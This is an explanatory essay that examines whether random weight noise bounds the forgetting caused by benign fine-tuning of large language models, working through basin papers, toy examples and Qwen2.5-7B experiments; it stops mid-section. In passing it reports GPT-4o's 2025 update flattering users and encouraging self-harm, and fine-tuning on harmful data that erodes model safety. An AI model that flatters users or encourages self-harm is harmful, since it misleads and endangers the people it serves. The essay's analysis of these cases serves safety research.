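# Does random noise in a model's weights bound the damage done by later benign fine-tuning?

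## Background: weights, noise and forgetting

A large language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, several billion numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the finished model further on new data. This can make the model better at a new task but worse at things it could already do, even when the new data is harmless. Developers find the damage hard to foresee because they often don't know what data later users will choose. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding random noise to the weights, measuring how much worse the model gets, and treating the result as an upper limit on the damage from later benign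 fine-tuning. Whether this limit holds depends on what "damage", "benign" and "noise" mean, and on some unfamiliar geometry.

### Loss and benchmark scores

A model's weights, written as one long list, are a point in a space with d dimensions, where d is the number of weights. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how training moves this point. The model reads a stretch of text and, at each position, gives some probability p to the token that comes next. The loss at that position is −log p, the negative log-likelihood (NLL), and the loss on a whole text is the average over its positions. The loss is zero if p is 1, 0.69 if p is 0.5, and 4.6 if p is 0.01. Each training step computes which small change to each weight would lower the average loss and makes that change, and training repeats this step many times.

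Some papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the average NLL. An NLL of 3.05 corresponds to a perplexity of about 21, so the model's predictions are roughly as uncertain as a random choice among 21 equally likely tokens.

A benchmark score is a coarser measure, the average of the marks (1 or 0) that a judge gives a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. MMLU, a common benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. On AdvBench, a safety benchmark of harmful requests, Chen and colleagues give a safe response a 1.

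A change to a model's weights can raise its loss without lowering its score. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.9, and a change to the weights reduces this to 0.6. The loss on that answer rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the right answer is still the most likely one, so a model that always picks its most likely answer still scores 1. The score falls to 0 only when another option becomes more likely. The average score over many questions can therefore stay flat while the loss rises, then drop quickly when this happens on many questions at about the same time. Chen and colleagues moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, in a random direction. The likelihood-based measure changed smoothly, while scores on generated answers stayed nearly constant over a range and then collapsed. They doubt that this threshold effect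 is the whole explanation, because within the flat range the model often phrased its answers differently and still got them right. A claim that noise does more damage than fine-tuning means little without a stated measure of damage.

### Fine-tuning, forgetting and the word "benign"

Jurafsky and Martin define fine-tuning as taking a fully pretrained model and running additional training passes on new data, with the same loss as before. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical text, for example. Fine-tuning moves the model from one point in weight space to another. The update distance is the straight-line distance between these points, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights.

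Fine-tuning lowers the loss only on the new data, so nothing in the procedure protects what the model could do before. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) says that new training overwrites weights that earlier tasks rely on. This is usually called catastrophic forgetting, though many cases are milder than the name suggests. A survey table in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists a loss of about 2% on MMLU from running two common post-training methods one after the other, and a drop of about 10% in a study of repeated fine-tuning. In another entry, some models degraded sharply while others barely changed.

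A lower score also does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge. One of the papers in the same table concludes that fine-tuning skews the model's inference about which task it faces but leaves the underlying capability in place. Forgetting is best defined as a measured rise in loss or fall in score on old material, whatever the cause. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) use this definition in the controlled experiments in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They pretrain small models on C4, a large collection of web text, fine-tune them on other data, and measure how much perplexity on C4 rises.

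"Benign" has two meanings in this literature. Ordinarily, benign fine-tuning is further training on data with no harmful content, such as Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions paired with responses. Chen and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for fine-tuning on data similar to what the model originally trained on. Their example is Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. They call training on Alpaca "normal" fine-tuning because its data differs in distribution from the original, though they acknowledge in a footnote that earlier work called this benign. The ordinary sense matters more to anyone releasing a model, since users choose data for its usefulness to them and seldom for its similarity to training data they have never seen. Results for data similar to the original may therefore not hold for Alpaca.

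### Why test a model before anyone fine-tunes it

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for damage and reverse it. When outside testers found that OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which they say is downloaded over three million times a month. No one can recall those copies or centrally monitor their use. They also cite experiments in which both benign and malicious fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released. The NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency, likewise says that developers who publish weights can no longer control or see what users do with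 them. In April 2025, open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models in the data behind the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*.

The developer can test some fine-tuning before release, but those tests cover only the datasets, learning rates and run lengths the developer chose. The first outside user may fine-tune on a different dataset.

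Users who fine-tune a model have the new data but lack the original training data. This limits their use of replay, a standard remedy for forgetting that mixes some of the original data into the fine-tuning set. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) states that replay is rarely possible in practice because the pretraining data of most modern models is partly or wholly proprietary. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) also describes the original data as often inaccessible.

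A test of the model alone is therefore appealing. Adding noise requires only the weights, a source of random numbers, and some text or questions to measure the old abilities, with no training or guesses about later data. But for a given model and noise strength, the test gives the same number whichever dataset comes next, while actual forgetting varies from dataset to dataset.

### Gaussian noise and its length

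Adding isotropic Gaussian noise to a model means adding a separate random number to each weight, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with the same standard deviation, σ, for every weight. "Isotropic" means that the noise spreads equally in all directions. The exact condition, for σ = 1, is that the noise's component along any fixed direction has an average square of 1 (Vershynin, *High-Dimensional Probability*). The model's noise sensitivity at a given σ is the average rise in loss, or fall in score, over many draws of this noise.

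Springer and colleagues scale their noise by the covariance of the distribution used to initialize the weights before pretraining. Parts of the network with more widely spread initial weights receive more noise, so the noise is not strictly isotropic.

Each number in the draw is random, but the length of the whole draw is almost fixed. By Pythagoras, the squared length is the sum of d squared numbers. Each square averages σ², so the sum averages dσ², and the length should be near σ√d. Individual squares fall above or below their average, but with billions of terms these differences very nearly cancel.

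When d = 7 billion and σ = 0.003, the model's weights move a total distance of about σ√d = 0.003 × 83,666 ≈ 251.0. (Chen and colleagues give 250.99 for the same setting.) The total is large even though a typical weight moves by only about 0.003, because it combines the displacements of seven billion weights.

Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, proves that for σ = 1 the variance of a random noise vector's length never exceeds 2 in any number of dimensions. In his simulation of 100 draws in a million dimensions, where √d is exactly 1,000, the average length was 1000.03 and the variance was 0.44. When his bound is scaled to σ = 0.003, the standard deviation is at most about 0.004 for a length of 251, so practically every draw falls between 250.98 and 251.02.

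Vershynin calls this the thin shell phenomenon. In high dimensions, almost no draws leave the model close to where it began, because there is so little volume near the centre, even though the bell curve is highest at zero. An experimenter can therefore set the distance by choosing σ, then compare the noise with a fine-tuning update of the same length.

### Random directions are nearly perpendicular to fixed ones

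Two changes to a model's weights can have the same length but different effects, because direction matters too. Suppose one arrow runs from the centre of a globe to the North Pole, and a second runs from the centre to a random point on the surface. If the point lies near the equator, the two arrows are close to perpendicular. This happens fairly often on an ordinary globe, because half the surface lies within 30 degrees of the equator.

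As the number of dimensions grows, there is still only one north–south axis, but there are more sideways directions, and a random arrow's length is spread across all of them. The band around the equator that holds most of the points therefore gets thinner. Lecture slides from Shanghai Jiao Tong University include a theorem that quantifies this for a solid ball of radius 1. In seven billion dimensions, over 99% of the ball lies within 0.00004 of the flat slice through the equator, wherever one puts the North Pole.

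Vershynin shows that the component of Gaussian noise along any fixed direction follows a bell curve, here with standard deviation σ. In the seven-billion-weight example, the noise is 251 units long, and its component along the chosen direction is typically about 0.003 units. The angle between the noise and that direction is typically within a thousandth of a degree of a right angle.

The direction has to be fixed before the noise is drawn, because the noise always lies entirely along its own direction. The direction in which a particular dataset would push the model does not depend on the noise draw, so the noise will be almost perpendicular to it. An update 251 units long entirely in that direction would move the model about 80,000 times as far along it as the noise does.

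Chen and colleagues use this geometry to explain why random noise seems to miss the directions that would improve a model. They argue that such directions exist but are so sparse that a random draw has almost no component along them. The same argument applies to rare directions in which the loss rises steeply.

### Curvature in one dimension

How much a step in the weights raises the loss depends on how sharply the loss curves along that step. Suppose a single weight is at the value that minimizes the loss, with all the others held fixed. The slope there is zero, so a small step x in either direction raises the loss by about ½hx², where h is the curvature. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.01 when h = 2 and by about 1 when h = 200. Doubling the step quadruples the rise. If the step is random with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average rise is about ½hσ², since the average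 of x² is σ².

Real models only approximate this picture. Training usually stops a little short of a true minimum, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so some directions still lead downhill. Their measurements on a small version of GPT-2, with 127 million weights, show the valley shape at low noise. The model's NLL was 3.05 with no noise, 3.07 at σ = 0.005 and 3.13 at σ = 0.010. Doubling the noise took the rise from 0.02 to 0.08, the fourfold increase that the formula predicts, although a figure as small as 0.02 is sensitive to rounding. At higher noise, the NLL rises faster than the formula predicts. At σ = 0.020 it was 3.68, a rise of 0.63, nearly eight times the rise at half that noise. At σ = 0.035 it was 7.41, which takes the perplexity from about 21 with no noise to more than 1,600.

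In a model with many weights, the loss has its own curvature along each direction, and a matrix called the Hessian describes them all. Isotropic noise has no preferred direction, so at small σ the rise in loss it causes reflects the average curvature.

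## What exactly is claimed, and the informal argument for it

The paper behind the noise proposal first appeared in May 2025 as *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025). Its abstract describes a basin, a region of weight space in which models perform nearly identically and outside which they lose all their capabilities. (Peng, Chen and colleagues describe a similar "safety basin", in which random weight changes leave a model about as safe as before.) The programme of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists the paper as *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. In the abstract for that version, Chen, Dong and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning should preserve earlier abilities if it stays inside the basin.

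In a version dated 15 March 2026, Chen and colleagues go further and call the degradation under Gaussian noise an "empirical upper bound" for the degradation under benign fine-tuning. Their reason is that fine-tuning, unlike random noise, "aims to enhance" the model. This claim compares two amounts of damage and does not depend on the update staying inside the basin. The conference abstract does not make this comparison.

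Two months before the paper first appeared, Springer and colleagues had also added noise to pretrained models. They call noise a "simple generic modification" and present it as a warm-up to their fine-tuning experiments. They warn that fine-tuning may change the weights in a more structured way than noise does, so they also fine-tune the models to check whether the same trend appears. They do not claim that the damage from noise limits the damage from fine-tuning.

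The phrase "empirical upper bound" is awkward because an upper bound normally covers every case of some kind, including untried ones, while an empirical result covers only the runs that somebody made. If the phrase means only that noise did more damage than fine-tuning in the reported experiments, a developer can't infer anything from it about the next user's run. To be useful before release, the claim has to cover new runs, and it could do so in at least four ways.

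### Four readings of the claim

Let R(v) be the rise in the old loss when the weights change by v, and let N(σ) be the average of R over many draws of noise with strength σ. Let u be a fine-tuning update and |u| its length. R can instead be the fall in a benchmark score, as long as the same measure is used for both noise and fine-tuning.

The **equal-distance bound** says that fine-tuning does no more damage than noise of the same length. Since noise in d dimensions has length σ√d, the matching strength is |u|/√d, and the claim is

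R(u) ≤ N(|u|/√d).

Because the lengths are equal, the claim is only about direction. A single benign fine-tuning run refutes it if the run raises the old loss more than the matched noise does on average, with enough noise draws to rule out luck.

For the **fixed-noise bound**, someone names one strength σ₀ and claims that

R(u) ≤ N(σ₀)

for every ordinary fine-tuning run, whatever its length. One ordinary run that does more damage refutes this. "Ordinary" needs a definition in advance (which kinds of data, which learning rates, how many steps), or a defender can dismiss any awkward run as unusual.

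If the update is shorter than the noise, and noise does more damage as it gets stronger, then the equal-distance bound implies the fixed-noise bound. The reverse is not true. Suppose a fine-tuning run moves a seven-billion-weight model 5 units, while noise with σ = 0.003 moves it 251. The noise is about 50 times as long, so under the quadratic rule for small steps it does about 2,500 times as much damage as noise 5 units long. The update could therefore be 2,000 times as harmful as noise of its own length and still satisfy the fixed-noise bound.

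The **ranking claim** is about two models, A and B. If F is the forgetting that follows the same kind of fine-tuning, the prediction is

if N_A(σ) < N_B(σ), then F_A < F_B.

Read strictly, the ranking claim is refuted by one pair of models in the wrong order. A more reasonable reading treats it as a tendency, which would fail if noise sensitivity and forgetting showed no correlation across many models. Neither of the bounds above implies the ranking claim. Suppose noise raises A's loss by 1.0 and B's by 2.0, while fine-tuning raises A's by 0.9 and B's by 0.3. Noise does more damage than fine-tuning in both models, yet A, which is less sensitive to noise, forgets more. Conversely, even a perfect ranking would not limit how much any model forgets. Su and Zhang (2026) point out in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* that ranking individual facts by risk likewise does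 not establish how likely any given fact is to survive.

A model can forget less simply by learning less, so a fair test of the ranking claim has to account for how well each model learned the new data. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tunes each pretrained model in several ways and records the lowest loss each one reaches on the new data. It takes the highest of these minimum losses as a common target, which every model can meet, and compares how well the models that meet it still predict the pretraining data. It also scales the noise in each layer to between 0.9% and 2.5% of the length of that layer's weights. Otherwise a model with larger weights would receive relatively weaker noise and might look robust for that reason alone.

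The **worst-case certificate** is a proved limit on the loss of performance S for every update up to some length r:

S(θ) − S(θ + v) ≤ B(r) for all |v| ≤ r.

Here θ is the model's original weights and B(r) is the limit, which covers all directions, including those an attacker would choose. The conference abstract claims a theoretical result of this type, in which basin size limits the degradation from any fine-tuning. If a short update did more damage than B(r), there would have to be either a mistake or a mismatch between the model in the theorem and the model in the experiment. The bigger danger is that the limit is true but useless because it allows complete degradation at realistic distances.

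These readings are useful for different decisions. A developer choosing which of two models to release could act on the ranking claim alone, but one who wants to know how bad the damage could get needs the fixed-noise bound or a certificate. The equal-distance bound would help only if the developer knew how far users would move the weights.

### Why fine-tuning might do less harm than noise

The informal argument is better than it first sounds. A trained model results from a very long search, so almost any random change to its weights should make it worse. Fine-tuning is also a search, and its steps lower the loss on real text. That text usually shares much with the original training data, including grammar, common facts and ways of reasoning. An update that wrecked the model's grammar would also raise the loss on the new text, so fine-tuning would steer away from it, whereas random noise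 is added without regard to any loss.

The argument allows fine-tuning to do some harm, as long as it does less than noise. Examples of forgetting therefore do not refute the argument by themselves.

A little algebra shows where the argument is strongest. For a small update,

R(u) ≈ s|u| + ½h|u|²,

where s is the slope of the old loss along the update and h is its curvature in that direction. With noise, positive and negative slopes cancel on average, which leaves only the curvature term. Fine-tuning keeps the slope term. If the new data resembles the old, a direction that runs downhill on the new loss should also run downhill on the old one, so s is negative and the update may even improve the old abilities.

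This supports the claim for fine-tuning that is benign in the narrow sense used by Chen and colleagues. With a dataset like Alpaca, the two slopes may disagree. And if pretraining ended close to a minimum of the old loss, s is near zero in every direction, so even fine-tuning on similar data can barely lower that loss. The change in the old loss then depends mainly on the curvature along the update, which need not be small just because the fine-tuning is meant to improve the model.

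### What the new objective leaves out

Fine-tuning "aims to enhance" performance only on the new data. It protects old abilities only to the extent that the new data exercises them. Fine-tuning a model on English customer-service conversations will probably preserve its English grammar, but those conversations provide no signal about whether it can still translate Latin.

The effect of replay supports this. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing pretraining data back in greatly reduces forgetting. If trying to improve the model on new data were enough to protect its old abilities, adding the old data would have made little difference.

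The other half of the argument is that random noise doesn't favor any particular direction in weight space. This is true, but it can make noise less damaging than training, because most of a random step will lie outside the sensitive directions if there are only a few of them.

Su and Zhang saw something like this when they studied stored facts in language models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For each fact they tracked the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest alternative. They computed eight directions in which the margins of a sample of facts changed fastest, then moved the trainable weights a small distance along combinations of those directions. At their standard learning rate, the correlation between the actual changes in margin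 and those predicted by a linear model was between 0.974 and 0.998. With random directions, it fell to 0.057 because the margins changed by less than the numerical error of running the model.

The random nudges had practically no effect on the model's knowledge of the old facts. The experiment shows that a model can seem unaffected by small random changes to its weights and still have directions in which its knowledge is easily altered. It does not establish that fine-tuning on new data moves the weights along those directions, because the researchers computed the directions from the old facts.

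A model with two weights, x and y, shows how training can move the weights in such a direction. Suppose the old loss is 9x² + y² and the model starts at the minimum of that loss, x = y = 0. From there, the old loss rises much faster along x than along y. A user then fine-tunes the model on harmless data whose loss is (x − 1)². This new loss depends only on x, so gradient descent increases x and leaves y unchanged. When x reaches 0.1, the new loss has fallen from 1 to 0.81, and the old loss has risen from 0 to 9 × 0.1² = 0.09.

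For a random step of the same length, x² and y² average 0.005 each, half of the squared length, so the old loss rises by 9 × 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.05 on average. The update improved the model on the new data as intended, but it did nearly twice as much damage as the average random step, so the equal-distance bound fails.

If the new loss had been (y − 1)² instead, training would have moved along y and raised the old loss by only 0.01, a fifth of the average for random steps. The noise test gives 0.05 in both cases, so it can overestimate or underestimate the damage, depending on the user's data.

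With two weights, the update cannot do more than twice the average damage in this kind of example. The gap can be larger with more weights. If we add 98 weights that behave like y, the old loss has one steep direction and 99 gentle ones. A random step of length 0.1 then raises the old loss by about 0.011 on average, because its length is spread over 100 directions. The update along x still raises it by 0.09, more than eight times as much.

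### Short updates and lazy training

Chen and colleagues also compare the lengths of fine-tuning updates with the size of the basin, and argue that ordinary updates are short enough to stay inside. They add that the weights of large models should need to move very little, based on the theory of lazy training. In the lazy limit, a model has so many weights that tiny changes to each are enough to fit the new data, and the model's outputs respond almost linearly to these changes throughout training.

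Suppose a model's output rises by 1 for every unit increase in any one of its weights, and fine-tuning has to raise the output by 1. With 100 weights, each can move by 0.01, for an update distance of 0.1. With 10,000 weights, each can move by 0.0001, for an update distance of 0.01. If the basin stays the same size or grows with scale, as the conference abstract indicates, then updates in a large enough model should be tiny relative to the basin.

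This is a good argument for the fixed-noise bound, since it suggests that real updates are much shorter than the noise that destroys a model. It supports the equal-distance bound much less strongly. The update in the example is short because the output is very sensitive along its direction. In the model with 10,000 weights, random noise of the same length, 0.01, typically changes the output by only about 0.01, while the update changes it by 1. If an old task depends on the same weights in the same way, its output also changes by 1, even if the model has more weights and the update is therefore shorter.

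Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear model. Suppose it starts with an error e on the new examples, and moving its weights by one unit changes its outputs on them by at most m. Fitting the examples then requires a move of at least e/m. Suppose also that each unit of movement in the directions used by the new examples changes the old outputs by at least γ. The old outputs must then change by at least γe/m. They prove a result of the same form for non-linear models in the lazy regime, up to constant factors and under smoothness conditions. Their proof uses the fact that training stays close to its starting point, which usually sounds reassuring, to show that the old outputs must change.

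The theorem covers training on a small number of examples with a squared-error loss, and its guarantee weakens as the dataset grows. Any change to the old outputs counts as damage, even an improvement. The theorem shows that a short update is not necessarily safe, but because of these limits it does not predict how much a language model will forget after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

A related problem is that researchers measure the basin's size with random steps, so a fine-tuning update shorter than the basin's radius can still leave it by moving in a direction where the basin is narrow. Such directions exist. In the conference abstract, the authors describe the worst-case directions as consistently sharp and report that adversarial fine-tuning, which uses data chosen to do harm, moves almost along them. Their argument about benign fine-tuning therefore depends on the update avoiding these directions,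 and the update's length cannot guarantee that.

Current models are also probably not lazy enough for the theory to apply. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that today's models are not in the ideal regime. Su and Zhang found that the effects of small nudges stayed proportional to the size of the nudge for a whole run, usually 40 steps, under plain gradient descent, but for only about ten steps under Adam, which is much more commonly used to train language models. In a model with 0.6 billion weights, forgetting a single fact took a change about 18 times larger than the largest one at which they had checked their linear model. The linear model was very accurate for small changes, but all five forecasts of forgetting that they based on it and registered in advance failed on new data.

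### Choosing the noise strength

These objections are weaker against the fixed-noise bound than against the equal-distance bound, but partly because the fixed-noise bound is so easy to satisfy. In the two-weight example, the harmful update raised the old loss by 0.09, more than the 0.05 from random steps of equal length. Random steps twice as long raise it by 0.20 on average, so anyone who chose that length after seeing the result could report that noise did more damage than fine-tuning.

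The same freedom exists in real models. In the small GPT-2 model described earlier, noise raised the NLL by 0.08 at σ = 0.010 and by 0.63 at σ = 0.020. If a fine-tuning run raised it by 0.5, the fixed-noise bound would fail with σ₀ = 0.010 and hold with σ₀ = 0.020. Strong enough noise destroys practically everything a model has learned, so for almost any fine-tuning run, some noise level does more harm. The existence of such a level is a fact more about noise than about fine-tuning.

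The bound becomes informative when someone chooses σ₀ before trying new runs, for example from the update distances of earlier runs or the damage those runs did. Even then, the choice may not carry over to the new runs. Su and Zhang had a similar problem with a different bound, on the probability that a model forgets a given fact. That bound failed in some of their experiments, so they designed a rule for when to rely on it. The rule screened out every failure in the experiments they had already run, but it failed on models with new starting weights.

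New data is an equally obvious risk for the noise test. Chen and colleagues note that the degradation from fine-tuning varies with the data distribution. A σ₀ high enough for an instruction dataset may be too low for code or medical records.

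## Noise and fine-tuning directions compared in a 7-billion-weight model

Chen and colleagues first measured how far the weights of Qwen2.5-7B can move in a random direction before the model's scores fall. They then rescaled a fine-tuning update to the same length as the random noise and compared the harm done by the update and the noise, to separate the effect of the update's direction from the effect of its length.

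### How they measure a basin

They draw a random direction v, with one number for each weight, add αv to the model's weights θ, and score the resulting model for a range of values of α. If the numbers in v have a standard deviation of 1, α is the noise strength σ. They score the model on MMLU, AdvBench, GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and HumanEval (short Python programming tasks). The basin ends at the value of α where the score drops from its plateau.

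They report that pretraining creates a "basic capability" basin, and that later fine-tuning creates basins within it for abilities such as maths, coding and safety. Noise that leaves general knowledge intact can therefore wipe out a more specialised ability, so a claim about a model's basin has to name the benchmark.

One random direction might be unrepresentative, so they also run a statistical test over many. Such a test can show that exceptions are uncommon among random draws. If 100 independent directions all show the same plateau, for example, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of random directions lack it. This justifies using a few noise curves to represent the average over all draws. The test doesn't establish that fine-tuning directions usually have the plateau, because a fine-tuning update isn't a random draw.

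Basins also grow with model size in a comparison of models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. They grow more in distance than in σ, because the length of the noise is σ√d. At σ = 0.003, noise moves a model with 0.5 billion weights about 67 units and one with 32 billion weights about 537 units, but the typical movement along any one fixed direction is 0.003 in both. A wide basin in a large model is therefore weaker evidence about fine-tuning than its radius suggests.

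### Why the floor is flat

The loss of Qwen2.5-7B rises smoothly as the noise in its weights increases, while its benchmark scores stay level and then collapse. A simple calculation reproduces most of this pattern.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9, so the margin (the gap in log-probability between the two answers) is 2.2. Suppose also that noise adds a random amount to this margin, with mean zero and a standard deviation that doubles when the noise doubles. The model gets the question wrong only if the margin falls below zero.

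| Standard deviation of the change in margin | Average rise in loss | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | under 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 14% |

The rise in loss roughly quadruples each time the size of the perturbation doubles. There are almost no wrong answers at first because they require a change several times larger than the typical one.

Long answers make the drop much steeper. Suppose a solution to a maths problem has 200 tokens, each with the same margin, and a single wrong token ruins it. At the weakest noise in the table, 99.9% of solutions stay correct, but doubling the noise reduces that to about 6%. Real models lose less accuracy because, as Chen and colleagues observed, a model under noise can word its answer differently and still get it right.

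A model can be damaged in several ways without its score changing. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the score can't change by less than 0.6 percentage points, and newly failed problems can cancel out newly solved ones. The score also doesn't measure lost margin. In the earlier example, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.9 to 0.6 and the score stayed the same. If there were only two options, the margin would fall from 2.2 to 0.4. A later change that lowers the margin by 1 would have been harmless to the original model but now produces a wrong answer. This matters for published weights because one user may fine-tune them and pass them on to another.

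The shape of the curve creates another problem for the fixed-noise bound. If σ₀ is on the plateau, noise barely lowers the score, so the bound allows almost no drop from fine-tuning, and a small drop on one benchmark could refute it. If σ₀ is past the cliff, the bound is almost impossible to violate. Only a narrow range of σ₀ between the two gives a moderate limit. With NLL, the limit changes gradually, so a developer could state how much damage is acceptable and look for the corresponding noise strength.

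### Four different basin sizes

Chen and colleagues give 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 as the basin size in different places. Some of this spread could come from differences between models or benchmarks, but the numbers are too far apart to use interchangeably. In a model with seven billion weights, they correspond to these distances:

| Basin size (σ) | Distance in weight space |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 84 |
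| 0.003 | 251 |
| 0.01 | 837 |
| 0.03 | 2,510 |

The largest distance is 30 times the smallest, so if the quadratic rule held over the whole range, noise at 0.03 would raise the loss 900 times as much as noise at 0.001.

The largest figure, 0.03, is somewhat doubtful. Noise of 0.035 ruined the small GPT-2 model's predictions. A model with seven billion weights should tolerate more noise, but it would have to be far sturdier for its plateau to reach 0.03. The value of 0.003 matches the noise length of about 251 in the table of update distances, so it's the natural reference for comparing noise with actual fine-tuning. The choice of value affects which fine-tuned models count as inside the basin, including two in that table.

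### Three fine-tuning directions and a worst one

Chen and colleagues use optimisation to search for the direction that degrades the model fastest. The direction they find is one of the sharp directions mentioned in their abstract, and it lacks the wide plateau found along random directions. The true worst direction may be steeper still, because an optimiser can miss it.

They then find the directions of three fine-tunings by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. The first fine-tuned model is Qwen2.5-7B-1M, which can read up to a million tokens at once. The second comes from one pass through the Alpaca dataset, and the third from a short run on harmful data. They move the original model along each direction and score it on the way, so they can compare the fine-tunings with noise of equal length.

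Only the 1M direction resembles noise. The basin is narrower along the Alpaca direction, so at some distances, moving towards (and past) the Alpaca model lowers the score while noise of the same size leaves it intact. The harmful-data direction is close to the worst case.

The Alpaca result matters most for the noise proposal because Alpaca is benign in the ordinary sense, yet the direction it produces is more harmful than a random direction once both are long enough. If the quadratic rule applied out to the edge of the basin, a basin half as wide would mean the loss curves four times as sharply along that direction. The scores don't measure this curvature, because they stay the same until answers start to change.

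The resemblance between the 1M direction and noise is also weaker evidence than it looks, because loss can rise by quite different amounts along the two directions while both curves stay flat over the plateau. The plot supports the claim that moving towards the 1M model harms benchmark scores about as little as noise does, but it can't establish that the move does less harm to the model's predictions in general.

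### How far the models actually moved

The plots compare directions at equal length, but the real updates had very different lengths. Chen and colleagues list two lengths for fine-tuning on Alpaca, 0.25 and 3.14. They also include a distilled model, which is trained on another model's outputs. The third column below gives the strength of noise that has the same length as each update, assuming seven billion weights.

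| Change to the weights | Distance | Matching σ | Distance relative to the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, shorter update | 0.25 | 0.000003 | 0.1% |
| Alpaca, longer update | 3.14 | 0.00004 | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 | 0.0018 | 61% |
| Gaussian noise | 251 | 0.003 | 100% |
| Distilled model | 359 | 0.0043 | 143% |

The longer Alpaca update has to be scaled up about 80 times to match the length of the noise, and the shorter one about 1,000 times. The narrow Alpaca basin is therefore an extrapolation. The model a user would get from the longer run lies just over 1% of the way along a plot that extends to 251 units, where it is practically indistinguishable from the starting point.

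Stretching an update this far also changes its effect on the new task. In the earlier two-weight example, the loss on the new data was (x − 1)², and a complete fine-tuning run would end at x = 1, where that loss is zero. Stretching this update 80-fold puts the model at x = 80, which real training would never reach. The loss on the new data there is 6,241, compared with 1 before any fine-tuning. The informal argument for the noise bound applies to updates that improve the model on the new data, so a hugely overextended update is not a fair test of it. A longer training run would also tend to change direction instead of continuing in a straight line.

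A direct test would compare the actual Alpaca model with the base model plus random noise 3.14 units long, which needs a σ of about 0.00004. Benchmark scores would probably be useless, since both changes may be too small to affect them. The test would have to measure NLL on old data and average over enough noise draws to detect a very small rise.

The fixed-noise bound is much more likely to hold, because the noise is much longer than the Alpaca updates. Under the quadratic rule, noise at σ₀ = 0.003 raises the loss about 6,400 times as much as noise the length of the longer update, and about a million times as much as noise the length of the shorter one. These figures leave out any slope in the old loss along the update, which could matter over such short distances.

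The 1M model needs far less stretching, about 1.7-fold, so the plot tests its direction close to the distance the model actually moved. The model lies inside the basin if the basin size is 0.003, but well outside if the size is 0.001.

The distilled model lies beyond the 251-unit noise in either case, and would fall within it only if the basin size were 0.01 or more. The argument that fine-tuning preserves old abilities by staying in the basin therefore can't assure us that this model kept them. The distance doesn't show that it forgot anything either, since a trained step of that length might be useful even if a random one is destructive. The distance matters mainly because it shows that the lengths of real updates vary by a factor of more than 1,000, so a developer can't assume that the next user's update will be short.

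### What this means for the equal-distance bound

The evidence is compatible with the equal-distance bound when "benign" means training on data close to the original. The official 1M model's weights moved a long way, and moving in that direction affects benchmark scores in much the same way as noise. But this is one fine-tuning of one model. The bound also requires noise to be at least as harmful as fine-tuning, and because their effects are similar, a small error could hide a violation.

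If "benign" means merely harmless, the Alpaca plot is evidence against the bound. At some of the plotted lengths, a direction learned from ordinary instructions does more damage than noise of the same length, so the bound doesn't hold in general. But those lengths are much greater than those of the real updates, so the plot doesn't show whether the bound also fails for the Alpaca model a user would obtain.

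## Small models compared across four datasets and six training methods

The Qwen experiment compares directions within one model, mostly by benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues also train small language models from scratch in six ways, then measure how much each model's NLL on the kind of text it was first trained on rises under noise and after fine-tuning. This gives them several models to rank and a measure of damage that responds to small changes.

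All six models have the same design as the small GPT-2 model described earlier, which is the AdamW model in this comparison. They train for 40,000 steps on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web text GPT-2 was trained on. The fine-tuning datasets are Alpaca, C4, and the maths and code collections from OLMo, a family of open language models. All four are benign in the ordinary sense, but only C4 comes close to the narrow sense, because it is also web text.

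### Six ways to train the same model

The baseline is AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight) and divides it by a running measure of the gradient's typical size, so that weights move by similar amounts. It also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

Two of the models use Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM), which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* describes each SAM step as moving the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computing the gradient there, then returning to the starting point and applying that gradient. Computing two gradients roughly doubles the computation per step. Chen and colleagues try ρ = 0.1 and ρ = 1.0.

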